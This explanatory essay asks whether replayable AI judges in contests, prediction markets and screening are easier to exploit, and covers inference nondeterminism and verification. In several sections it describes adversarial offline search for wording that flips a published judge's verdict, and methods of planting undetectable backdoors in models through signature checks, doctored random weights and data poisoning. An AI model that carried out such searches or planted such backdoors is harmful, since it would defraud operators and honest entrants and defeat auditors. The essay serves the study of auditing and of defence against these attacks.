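# Does making AI judgments fully replayable also make them easier to exploit?

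## What a replayable AI judgment is and why people want one

An AI judge is a language model that gives a verdict, such as accept or reject, on an input. It can grade benchmark answers, screen résumés, rule on content-moderation appeals or settle bets. A judgment is replayable when anyone can rerun the same model on the same input, with the same prompt and settings, and get the same verdict. Replay lets outsiders check whoever runs the judge. But the model, prompt and settings they need for that check also let contestants test their entries privately before submitting them.

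### The judge as a function

It helps to write the judge as a function with several arguments:

$$\text{verdict} = J(\text{input};\ \text{weights, prompt, decoding settings, evidence, software})$$

The input is what is being judged, such as an essay or a claim. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Some developers let anyone download the weights and run the model, which is called open weights. The prompt is the standing instruction on what to decide and by what standard. A language model scores every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. The decoding settings are the rules for turning those scores into text, including the seed that fixes any random choices. The evidence is whatever the judge looks up itself, such as news reports. The software is the code that runs all of this.

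The operator is whoever runs the judge and announces its verdicts. The operator chooses the weights, the prompt, the decoding settings and the software. The judged party chooses the input. Nobody fully controls the evidence, because the operator decides where the judge may look but what it finds there depends on the rest of the world.

Each argument in the operator's hands is a way to change a verdict without touching the merits of the case. An operator who dislikes a result can reword the prompt, draw another seed or switch models, and then announce only the run that came out well. Someone who sees nothing but the verdict can't tell. The remedy is a pinned judge: the operator fixes the weights, prompt, decoding settings and software in advance and has no way to change them afterwards. Replay then means rerunning the pinned judge on the recorded input, along with any recorded evidence, and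 comparing the result with the announced verdict. (Even a fixed model can answer differently on different machines, so this takes more care than it sounds.)

### Referees with money on the result

Much of the demand for replay comes from prediction markets, where people bet on yes-or-no questions about real events and someone has to declare what happened. Kalshi, a US-registered exchange, settles disputes itself. Its rival Polymarket sends them to UMA, a third-party service that runs on a blockchain. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, and the proposal stands unless someone else posts a bond to challenge it. After a second challenge, holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on the question (The Defiant, 2026). Their votes are weighted by how many tokens they hold, so one large holder can outvote many small ones.

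Osipovich and Kessler (2026), in *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, reported for the Wall Street Journal in May that most of these voters are anonymous and that nothing stops them from ruling on their own bets. The Journal also analyzed blockchain records, and Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, summarizes the results. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. At least 60% of active UMA voters were directly linked to Polymarket accounts, and in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Bloomberg, quoted in DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, separately traced about half of all the UMA tokens voted on Polymarket disputes to nine wallets. Disputes are also becoming more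 common. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 Polymarket markets had triggered arbitration in 2026 by the middle of May, more than in all of 2025.

Barron's (2026) randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, people with live bets on the market took part in the vote, and they always voted the way they had bet. That share is far higher than the Journal's one in five. The two newspapers looked at different sets of disputes, and linking an anonymous wallet to a bettor requires some investigation, so I would treat both shares as rough.

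A match between someone's vote and their bet doesn't prove corruption, since a person who sincerely thinks the answer is No will bet No and vote No. But the people who vote on an outcome have often bet on it too, and nobody can rerun the vote without the money to see whether the result stays the same.

A near-unanimous UMA vote is weak evidence that the outcome is correct. UMA pays voters who side with the winning outcome and penalises those who don't. DeFi Rate points out that this rewards following the largest bloc, so near-unanimity is expected whether or not the bloc is right. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 98.6% of voting power backed "No" on whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace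 deal* reports that later that month 99% backed "Yes" on a market of more than $120 million about a "permanent" US–Iran peace deal, while critics objected that the deal was only an interim measure. In the Strategy dispute, Polymarket also issued a clarification of the market on June 1, a day after the deadline in the question, which in the terms of J is an operator changing the prompt after the bets are in.

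Two older disputes are often cited. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post from a company developing an AI-based referee, describes a market on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. A single holder with more than 25% of UMA's tokens forced a "Yes" without any evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets paid out on it. The second market, which drew more than $200 million in trading, was on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Several news outlets called it a suit, but UMA's token holders ruled that it wasn't one. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) notes that UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur rejected the charge of manipulation. The charge is hard to prove here because reasonable people disagree about what a suit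 is, and Polymarket would have faced that argument with any referee. A lawsuit reported in July in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes is itself open to manipulation.

A prominent UMA voter who goes by "Scout" admitted to voting on markets in which he held positions, and defended it. He told the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". An AI judge appeals to people in this business because it is fairly well informed and has no bets of its own, so it might let them avoid that choice.

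### Judges that change without notice

Putting a model in the voters' place doesn't help much if the model can change from one week to the next. Most people reach a commercial model through an endpoint, an address that takes their text and returns an answer, and they can't see what runs behind it. Providers often change the model without telling anyone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists the ordinary reasons why they might do so: a safety update, a cheaper configuration, or new infrastructure.

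*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, including on endpoints that serve open-weight models. The study queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, each time requesting a single token and the probability the model gave it. Because there was no list of true changes to check against, the study reported a change only when its test statistic rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. So an operator who uses an open model through somebody else's server can't assume the model will stay the same.

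The changes can be large. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June with no change in the version name. That model is long obsolete, but it is still normal for a model to change without a new version name. If an AI judge changed this way, two people with identical cases could get opposite verdicts a month apart, and neither could find out why. Such changes also undermine any test of the judge's accuracy, because the model in use may not be the one that was tested. *Silent Updates* (2026) makes a similar point about compliance documents, which may describe a model other than the one in service.

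### Hall's proposal

In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto in January 2026, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the venture firm a16z, proposed a solution to both problems. A market's creator would specify the exact prompt and the exact model, identified by a timestamped version. The blockchain would hold a commitment to that choice, a published fingerprint that could later be used to prove nobody had altered it. Before betting, traders could read the full setup, including the sources the model may consult, and stay out if they disliked it. When the market was due to be settled, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid.

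Hall claims that this resists manipulation strongly, "though not absolutely", because the model owns no tokens, nobody can bribe it, and its outputs are harder to edit than a web page. He grants that models misread articles and invent facts, but argues that the judge need not be perfect as long as it is predictable, since traders who know which model they are betting on can account for its errors in their prices.

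There is some evidence that models can settle disputed markets tolerably well. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets, told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision, ran each model three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's final ruling in 89.58% of the markets and GPT-4o in 78.38%. These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. Agreement with UMA is a strange measure, though, when the complaint is that UMA gets things wrong, because a model that reproduced every rigged vote would get a perfect score. The repeat runs are more relevant to replay. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs in 96% of the markets, and GPT-4o did so in only 64%.

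Gensyn makes a similar case in more formal terms. It calls a referee credibly neutral if its answer depends on the truth and the state of the world and never on who has bet what. It argues that fixing a model's weights and prompt before the market opens comes close to this, and it also uses the property to justify a higher voting threshold for overturning the referee. Gensyn admits that neutrality alone is easy to achieve, since an inanimate object is neutral too.

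Hall considers two attacks. Someone could plant stories in the news sources that the prompt names, which he thinks would be expensive with major outlets but feasible with small ones. Someone could also poison the model's training data, but they would have to do it far in advance and with uncertain results. He does not consider that someone could use the published specification to run the same judge privately and try inputs until one works. Gensyn comes closer to describing this attack. It warns that a language model's mistakes follow patterns an attacker can learn, and suggests audits on old questions and bounties for finding biases.

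### What a party writes and what a judge looks up

The omission is easier to understand in a prediction market, because traders there submit no text to the judge. The question is already fixed when they bet, and the verdict depends on evidence that the judge gathers. To influence it, a cheat has to change something in the world. Hall mentions a contract on territorial control in Ukraine that depended on one online map, which somebody allegedly edited. Gensyn describes a Paris temperature market in April 2026 that relied on a single airport sensor. Its readings differed from every other weather source in the city, one trader won over $21,000, and the authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with the sensor, possibly with a hairdryer. Such tricks sometimes work, but they take effort, other people can notice them, and the number of maps and sensors to tamper with is limited.

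A party who submits text, by contrast, controls every character of it. They can write a thousand versions and submit only one, and nobody else will know that the others existed. A private copy of the judge is therefore most useful when the verdict depends on submitted text. It can also help in a market, where someone planning to plant a story could first test which story would change the verdict, and the market's creator could test the wording of the question. But both would still have to get their text in front of the judge, whereas applicants and contestants are invited to submit theirs.

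Predictability also has different effects in a prediction market and in a contest that pays a fixed sum for an accepted entry. If traders know that a judge leans towards "Yes" in unclear cases, they buy "Yes" and the price rises, which removes most of the advantage before the verdict arrives. Hall is describing this effect when he says that traders can price in a model's foibles. In the contest, no price adjusts and nobody takes the other side of the bet, so whoever finds a quirk in the judge collects its full value.

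### A contest with a published judge

Suppose a contest pays $50,000 for any entry that an AI judge accepts. Before entries open, the operator writes down what an entry must achieve to deserve the prize, fixes the judge, and publishes its weights, prompt, decoding settings and software. Entries are plain text and the judge looks nothing up, so J needs no evidence argument and only the entry can vary.

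This benefits honest entrants. If the operator announces a rejection, an entrant can replay the judge to check whether it rejected the entry. An operator who wants to save $50,000, or steer it to a friend, can't secretly swap the model or add a line to the prompt.

An entrant whose work does not deserve the prize has the same files. They can repeatedly reword the entry and run the judge, looking for a flip, which is a change of verdict caused by wording that leaves the merits of the case unchanged. Doing this on a private copy, where the operator can't see it, is called offline search. The judge's false-positive rate, the share of undeserving inputs that it accepts, may have looked low when the operator tested it on ordinary entries, but this entry was chosen because it passes. When the entrant submits it, the judge accepts it. Anyone who replays the verdict finds that every detail matches,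 and the operator owes $50,000.

If the operator had kept the judge secret, this entrant would have had to guess how it would rule, and the honest one would have had to take the operator's word for the verdict. The questions are how much publishing the judge raises an undeserving entrant's chance of winning, and whether the honest entrant could check the verdict some other way, without everyone getting a copy to practise on.

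## What must be fixed for a rerun to give the same verdict

The honest entrant's check works only if a rerun gives the same answer as the original run. A rerun can differ because the scores a model uses to choose each token (a word or piece of a word) vary slightly from run to run. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed removes chance from the choice of token, but doesn't stop the scores from varying. At a temperature of zero, the model always writes the token with the highest score. At higher temperatures, it picks among the likely tokens at random, and a fixed seed repeats the same random numbers on every run.

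For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to and including Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

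### How the order of a sum changes the result

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits. Many language models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, where the next number it can represent after 1 is 1.0078125. The hardware rounds anything in between to the nearer of the two.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with three numbers: 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The true sum is 1.0043. In BF16 the result depends on which two come first:

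$$(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 0.0043 + 1 \rightarrow 1.0078125$$

$$(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1 + 0.0027 \rightarrow 1$$

Together, the two small numbers are just big enough to push the total past the halfway point, so it rounds up. If they are added to 1 separately, each is too small to change the total. In a 32-bit format both orders give the same answer here, but another example from Yuan and colleagues (0.1, −0.1 and 0.2) leaves a difference in the last digits even in 32 bits.

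A language model computes an enormous number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. The routines that do this arithmetic on a graphics chip, called kernels, often split a long sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and then combine the subtotals. How they split it depends on the size of the workload. A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch because that is much faster, so the order of the additions behind one verdict can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

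Thinking Machines Lab found that parallel hardware is rarely why reruns differ, although people often blame it on the theory that whichever part of the chip finishes first adds its subtotal first. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got the same bits every time. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, also found that the number of other requests in a batch often affected the result, but their text never did.

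The chip also matters, because the standard software picks different kernels on different chip models, and the circuits that do most of the multiplication round differently from one generation of NVIDIA chips to the next (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*).

### From a rounding error to a different verdict

Usually none of this changes the output, because the leading token is well ahead. Yuan and colleagues report a case where it wasn't. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

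Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a server with other traffic. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but once they differed they rarely matched again for long, because each run was then continuing a different sentence.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasons at length before it answers. On a set of competition mathematics problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points in BF16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. That set is small, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On a larger set, the standard deviation in BF16 was about one point. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) also traces changed answers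 in five open models to 16-bit rounding.

Having a judge write out its reasons before its verdict makes the verdict easier to understand, but harder to replay. If the judge replies with a single word, a rerun can change the verdict only when "accept" and "reject" are almost equally likely. If it writes its reasons first, a near-tie can occur at any of several hundred tokens, and one different word early on may lead it to a different conclusion.

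### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to make the kernels add in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that involve long sums, and with these batch-invariant kernels all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though the lab had put little effort into speed. The lab's matrix multiplication alone was about 20% slower. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a popular program for running models, adopted the method. Gond and colleagues found that using it cut SGLang's output per second by 24% to 36%. The slowdown may be shrinking, since Cankaya cites DeepSeek's report of minimal overhead for the batch-invariant kernels in its V4 models. But such kernels don't, by themselves, make two different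 chip models produce the same results.

Higher-precision arithmetic reduces rounding errors without changing the order of operations. 32-bit weights take twice the memory of 16-bit ones, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores most weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 just before use. Cooper and colleagues report that it needs 34% less memory than full 32-bit and leaves fewer than 3.4% of problems with diverging answers. But it saves no time, because the chip still has to read the weights at 32-bit size.

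Cooper and colleagues combined 32-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of addition. In seven test multiplications, their results matched to the last bit on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. LayerCast's results never matched on all three. Their method also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It covers only matrix multiplications, which make up most of a model's computation.

LLM-42 lets the server generate tokens in the ordinary fast way and corrects them afterwards. After every few dozen tokens, the server recomputes them all at once in a check of fixed size, so the check's sums always run in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the check's, discards the rest and continues from there. The check takes little time because a model can process existing tokens together but has to generate new ones one by one.

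LLM-42 checks only the requests that need a repeatable answer. In a test where one request in eleven needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch from 931 tokens per second to 415, while LLM-42 ran at 911. When every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 redid at most 11% of its tokens in tests that submitted all the requests at the start. Its results are repeatable only on the same kind of chip.

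Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, leaves the operator's software unchanged and has the checker do the extra work. The operator records the batch size at each step, along with details of the hardware and software. The checker then predicts every rounding error with a program that runs on an ordinary processor. This program reproduced the internal values that Qwen3-4B's main components produced on four NVIDIA chips. In one test, all 71 million values matched.

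The operator loses almost no speed, but the checker's program is slow. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would keep about three server processors busy for a day, and probably at least ten times that many once overhead is included. With overhead, a single judgment would take roughly a quarter of an hour on one processor. The method also doesn't work for some kernels for compressed weights, which add numbers in whatever order the hardware finishes, so no record can make them repeatable.

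Most of these drawbacks matter much less to a contest than to a company with millions of users. An operator with 500 entries can run the judge on a reserved machine, one entry at a time, and say which chip it uses so that entrants can rent the same one. Being able to reproduce verdicts exactly also lets entrants search offline more reliably for entries the judge will favor.

### Settling a disagreement

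Suppose the entrant's rerun gives "accept" and the operator's gives "reject". Someone has to decide which of them ran the judge properly. A third run would settle it, but only if both sides trust a referee who has the hardware to run the whole model. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, a project of Gensyn and its academic partners, designed a procedure for a referee with far less computing power:

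1. Two parties run the same model on the same input, and each sends the referee a fingerprint of its result. If the fingerprints match, there is no dispute.
2. If they differ, each party sends fingerprints from several points during the run. The referee finds the stretch where the two runs part and asks for more closely spaced fingerprints within it, until only one step is left. For a judge writing out its verdict, a step would be the calculation of one token.
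3. Each party then sends a fingerprint for every operation in that step, such as a single matrix multiplication. The referee checks these against the party's earlier fingerprints, so that nobody can change their story, and finds the first operation on which the parties differ.
4. Both parties reveal their record of that operation: what kind it was, where its inputs came from, and fingerprints of its inputs and outputs.
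5. If the records show different kinds of operation, the referee looks up the model's structure. If they show different inputs, the referee traces the input back to the weights or to an earlier operation on which both parties agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes that one operation.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power the full model needs. If at least one party is honest, the referee gets the correct result. If both cheat, the referee can expose one of them but will accept the other's wrong answer.

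The procedure assumes that honest parties always get identical bits. Otherwise, two honest people with different chips would get different results, and the referee would rule that one of them had cheated. Gensyn therefore wrote RepOps, a library that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With RepOps, the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama model took about twice as long to run on an A100. A 1-billion-weight version took 58% longer on an A100 and more than three times as long on an older T4. As Arun and colleagues describe it, RepOps works only in 32-bit arithmetic and on one chip at a time, which rules out the largest models.

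### Judges behind a commercial endpoint

An operator who rents a model through a commercial endpoint can't use any of these remedies, because the provider controls the machines. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) measured how far judges rented this way are from replayable. They preregistered their tests, setting the pass marks before collecting the data. Over two campaigns they logged 52,988 request attempts, but the two main results are based on only 31 groups of solutions and 100 replayed requests.

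In the first campaign, a model at temperature zero read all or part of a worked solution to an arithmetic problem and gave the probability that it was correct. Each problem had four solutions. Zhu and Zhang repeated some of the requests in the same session and used a rank correlation to compare how the two rounds ordered the four solutions. The correlation is 1 when two orders are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. They required a median correlation of 0.90 and got 0.400.

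The order of the solutions changed even though their probabilities hardly moved, with a median change of 0.0067. For 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so their probabilities were almost equal and a tiny change was enough to reorder them. Zhu and Zhang attribute this to their choice of tasks.

The second campaign is closer to what a replay involves. A judge ranked ten solutions at a time, and at least 24 hours later Zhu and Zhang sent 100 of the requests again, identical to the byte. They required the same full ranking in 99% of cases and got it in 78%. (They had not fixed every part of this campaign beforehand, but they had fixed the replay test.)

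In a follow-up, repeats on the same day agreed 80.5% of the time and repeats on different days 80.0%, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from the provider changing the model overnight. Repeats from three other providers agreed no more than 88% of the time. Nothing returned with the answers indicated that the results would vary. DeepSeek returns a code that identifies its configuration, and the code never changed, even though its rankings agreed only 87.9% of the time. One provider refuses requests at temperature zero.

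Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight judge on their own server with batch-invariant kernels. 98.7% of its rankings agreed when the server had no other traffic, and 89.3% agreed when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. This is hard to reconcile with Thinking Machines Lab's 1,000 identical answers. The test covered one model on one server, and nobody recorded the graphics driver version, so the cause is still unknown. An operator should still test a supposedly repeatable judge under realistic load before promising replays.

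### The same text or the same verdict

The 78% figure counts a change anywhere in a list of ten. In 95 of the same 100 replays, the judge put the same solution first, which is all a contest with one winner would need. Replay requires only the same verdict, so a judge can pass even if it words its explanation differently.

Identical text is still worth aiming for, because any difference in a rerun would then mean that somebody departed from the record. If reruns sometimes differ for innocent reasons, an operator who announces a false verdict in a close case can blame rounding, and nobody can show otherwise. A procedure like Verde's also won't work without exact matches.

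When exact replay isn't possible, the operator can define the verdict as the combined result of a fixed number of runs. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation of this for their rankings, combining three runs raised agreement from about 80% to 94%, five runs to 98%, and nine to 99.9%. The operator has to set the number beforehand and count every run; otherwise they could rerun the judge until it gives the answer they want. More runs don't help with a true tie, though. In a simulation of the first campaign, the rankings never reached the required agreement in 500 attempts, even with 748,000 calls.

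The rules must also specify how to treat malformed answers from the judge. When Zhu and Zhang counted malformed rankings as disagreements, agreement on their own quiet server fell from 98.7% to 92.8%.

### Keeping a copy of the evidence

All of this assumes that the model receives the same input each time, but a judge that reads the live web does not. Even a change of date can alter the output. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different chips, in cases that would otherwise have matched completely. An edited news article would change the input far more than a new date does.

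Hall's proposal has the market's creator name the model's sources in advance, but naming a news site doesn't preserve what was on it that day. The publisher may correct or delete the story, and a search engine may return its results in a different order. The operator therefore has to save what the model actually received: every search query, the results in order, the text of each page and the time of retrieval. A rerun then reads the saved copy and stays off the web. The operator should also publish a commitment to the archive along with the verdict, so that nobody can edit it later. (Whether the archive was honest to begin with is a separate matter, which a rerun can't settle.)

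Judges that choose their own searches are harder to replay. If a rounding difference changes one word of a query, the judge may request a page that isn't in the archive. The operator can prevent this by making the judge's output exactly repeatable, or by collecting all the evidence first and giving it to the judge in a single prompt.

### What to record

Cankaya's list for an exact rerun has five items: the chip model, the weights, the way the operator split the model across chips, the software versions and the batch size. To replay a verdict, an outsider needs these and the rest of J's arguments:

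- **Input and prompt:** the complete text that reached the model, including anything the software inserted, such as a date.
- **Weights:** the exact file, in the compressed form that the operator ran, with its fingerprint.
- **Decoding settings:** the temperature, the seed, the length limit and the routine that turns the seed into choices.
- **Software:** the version of every program and driver involved, and any custom kernels.
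- **Hardware:** the chip model, the number of chips and how the operator divided the model among them.
- **Batch size:** one number for each step, unless tests under load show that it makes no difference.
- **Evidence:** the archived queries, results and pages, with retrieval times and a published commitment.
- **Output:** the full text, the rule that turns it into a verdict, the treatment of malformed answers, and the number of runs with the method of combining them.

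## What replay proves and what it leaves unproved

Suppose the operator has recorded everything on this list, and an entrant reruns the judge and gets the verdict that the operator announced. The entrant now knows that the operator didn't make the verdict up. They may still wonder whether the operator chose this judge after reading the entries, whether it would have accepted the same work under another name, and whether the verdict was right. An auditor needs different kinds of access to answer each of these:

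| Question | What an auditor must see |
|---|---|
| Did the agreed judge run? | A commitment to the judge from before entries opened, and evidence that the operator used the same files |
| Did it run correctly? | The recorded input and output, and a rerun or some other check of the computation |
| Does it treat like cases alike? | Its verdicts on altered cases that the auditor chooses |
| Was the verdict right? | Evidence about the case from outside the judge |

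### Which judge ran, and how

An operator can run the agreed model but cut off the last page of an entry, or run a cheaper model and compute its output correctly. To rule out a swap, the auditor needs the operator to have committed to the model and prompt before entries opened. An operator who commits only after reading the entries could try twenty prompts and keep the one that favors a friend, and every replay with that prompt would match.

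Someone has to check the computation to rule out a faulty or invented run. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, describes Gensyn's software for this, which produces a receipt linking the model's answer to the model, the prompt and the settings. Another person can validate the receipt by checking that it is consistent and unaltered, or verify it by rerunning the job on their own hardware. Ortega and colleagues warn that a receipt "is not a lie detector". It doesn't show whether the prompt was truthful, the model was correct or a benchmark was well designed.

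Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* points out that cryptographic proofs and certified hardware can check a computation without anyone rerunning it. Like replay, these methods cover only the verdicts that somebody examines. A rejected entrant will replay their own case, but if the operator falsely announces that a friend's entry passed, other people can catch it only if they can see that entry.

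### The Houston teachers

A lawsuit over teachers' ratings in Houston shows what people lose when they can't recompute a score that affects them. From 2011 to 2015, the city's school district rated teachers partly with software from SAS, a private company. The software compared the progress of each teacher's students on standardized tests with the statewide average and gave the teacher one of five ratings. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In each of three school years, between 20% and 25% of them left.

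SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the school district. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas recorded the school district's admissions that it did not check the scores and that no teacher could replicate their own. The teachers' expert could not replicate them either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher.

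The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over drug tests, with no samples left to retest. An appeals court had ruled in 1982 that the controllers had a right to test the samples for themselves. The Houston court held that teachers likewise had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores, and it let their claim of unfair procedure go forward. The case never reached trial. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district settled in October, agreeing to drop the system and pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees. The American Federation of Teachers said in a press release that the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard.

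The teachers won only on the calculation of their scores. In a footnote, the court defined an accurate score as one that working software had correctly calculated from the right data. It treated whether the score measured good teaching as a separate question, which the teachers lost because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Education Week (2017) reports that they had also complained of bias against teachers of English-language learners or high-achieving students. Even if SAS had published everything and teachers had confirmed that their scores were calculated correctly, the scores could still have been biased or meaningless.

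Publishing the code alone would not have been enough either. Each score depended on other teachers' students, so checking one score required data on all of them. The same problem arises with an AI judge that ranks entries against each other, but not with one that rules on them one at a time. A right to recompute a score is also of little use unless someone has to act on the result. The district told teachers that it would not promptly correct a known mistake, because a new analysis would cost money and might change everybody else's scores.

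Making the software public would have carried less risk in Houston than in a contest with a published judge, because its input was students' test results, which a teacher can't repeatedly reword at home to find a higher score.

### Altered cases

An auditor has to run hypothetical cases to find out whether a judge treats like cases alike. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but the company that built it has made it approve returns from a secret list of favored people. In another version, the company sells tax evaders small changes that get a fraudulent return approved, such as writing "133 E 64th St." in place of "133 East 64th Street".

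A replay of any of these returns would match the original verdict, because the model really does give that verdict. The auditor would notice a problem only by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the name or how the address is written, and running the model again. They could do this on their own copy of the model, or the operator could run the altered cases for them.

Such tests are good at finding common faults. If an auditor alters 3,000 randomly chosen cases and no verdict changes, they can be about 95% confident that alterations of that kind flip fewer than one verdict in a thousand. But someone who wants an undeserved verdict doesn't choose cases at random and needs only one flip. They search offline by running the same experiment as the auditor, so it is hard to let the public test for unequal treatment without also letting entrants search for it.

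### Why open weights may not reveal a backdoor

An operator might publish the weights so that anyone can look for hidden favors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that for some models, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible inspection would find them. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets it change the verdict on any application by altering a few details, such as the last digits of the loan amount. It can then sell these alterations to customers. The bank's tests on ordinary applications find nothing, because those applications almost never contain the right alteration.

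One of their two methods uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model, which treats part of each input as a message and part as a possible signature. A valid signature overrides the normal verdict. Someone who can only submit inputs cannot feasibly find one on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Someone with the weights may spot the signature check, since this method doesn't hide it, but they still can't produce an input that triggers it.

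The other method hides the backdoor even from people who have the weights and the training data. It works on a simple kind of network whose first layer is made of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and contain a secret pattern. Adding the pattern to an input flips the verdict. An inspector could tell these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

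An auditor could therefore replay the whole training run, get the same weights and still miss the backdoor. Gensyn says outsiders can audit the training of its model open-1b. To rule out this kind of backdoor, such an audit would also have to establish where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the client could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together, as long as at least one server is honest.

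These proofs about visible weights cover networks with one hidden layer, which are far simpler than a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports a weakness in one version of the backdoor. An outsider can efficiently find alterations that work better than the secret pattern, so that version gives its owner no advantage over someone searching on a copy of the network.

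Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's backdoor lets the trainer turn any input into a very different one with almost the same output, which nobody else can feasibly do. The honest and backdoored networks are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. The backdoor works in some deeper networks, but the first layer has to be a fixed random matrix, whereas language models learn theirs.

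The results for language models are weaker or less practical. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers them only if honest developers also scramble their models with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, which Bogdanov and colleagues consider far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes another design by Draguns and colleagues that builds cryptography into a language model's weights. Nobody without the key can feasibly trigger the backdoor, but the design doesn't guarantee that an inspector would miss it.

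### How well defenders can do

Most backdoors that researchers have planted in language models are cruder. The attacker trains the model on examples that pair a trigger with the answer the attacker wants. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender with the weights and enough examples can always reconstruct the trigger rule of such a backdoor. The model had to learn the rule from labeled examples, so a defender with as many examples can repeat the training and recover the rule.

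Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attackers' models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was a kind that cryptographers use because it is hard to learn, both sides did no better than chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has inputs that trigger the backdoor, but a contest's auditor probably wouldn't have any until someone had used it. The proof also doesn't cover a trainer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

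Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no such examples. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the text that planted the backdoor, so the scanner gets the model to produce memorized text, then tests which phrases have an unusual effect on the model. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

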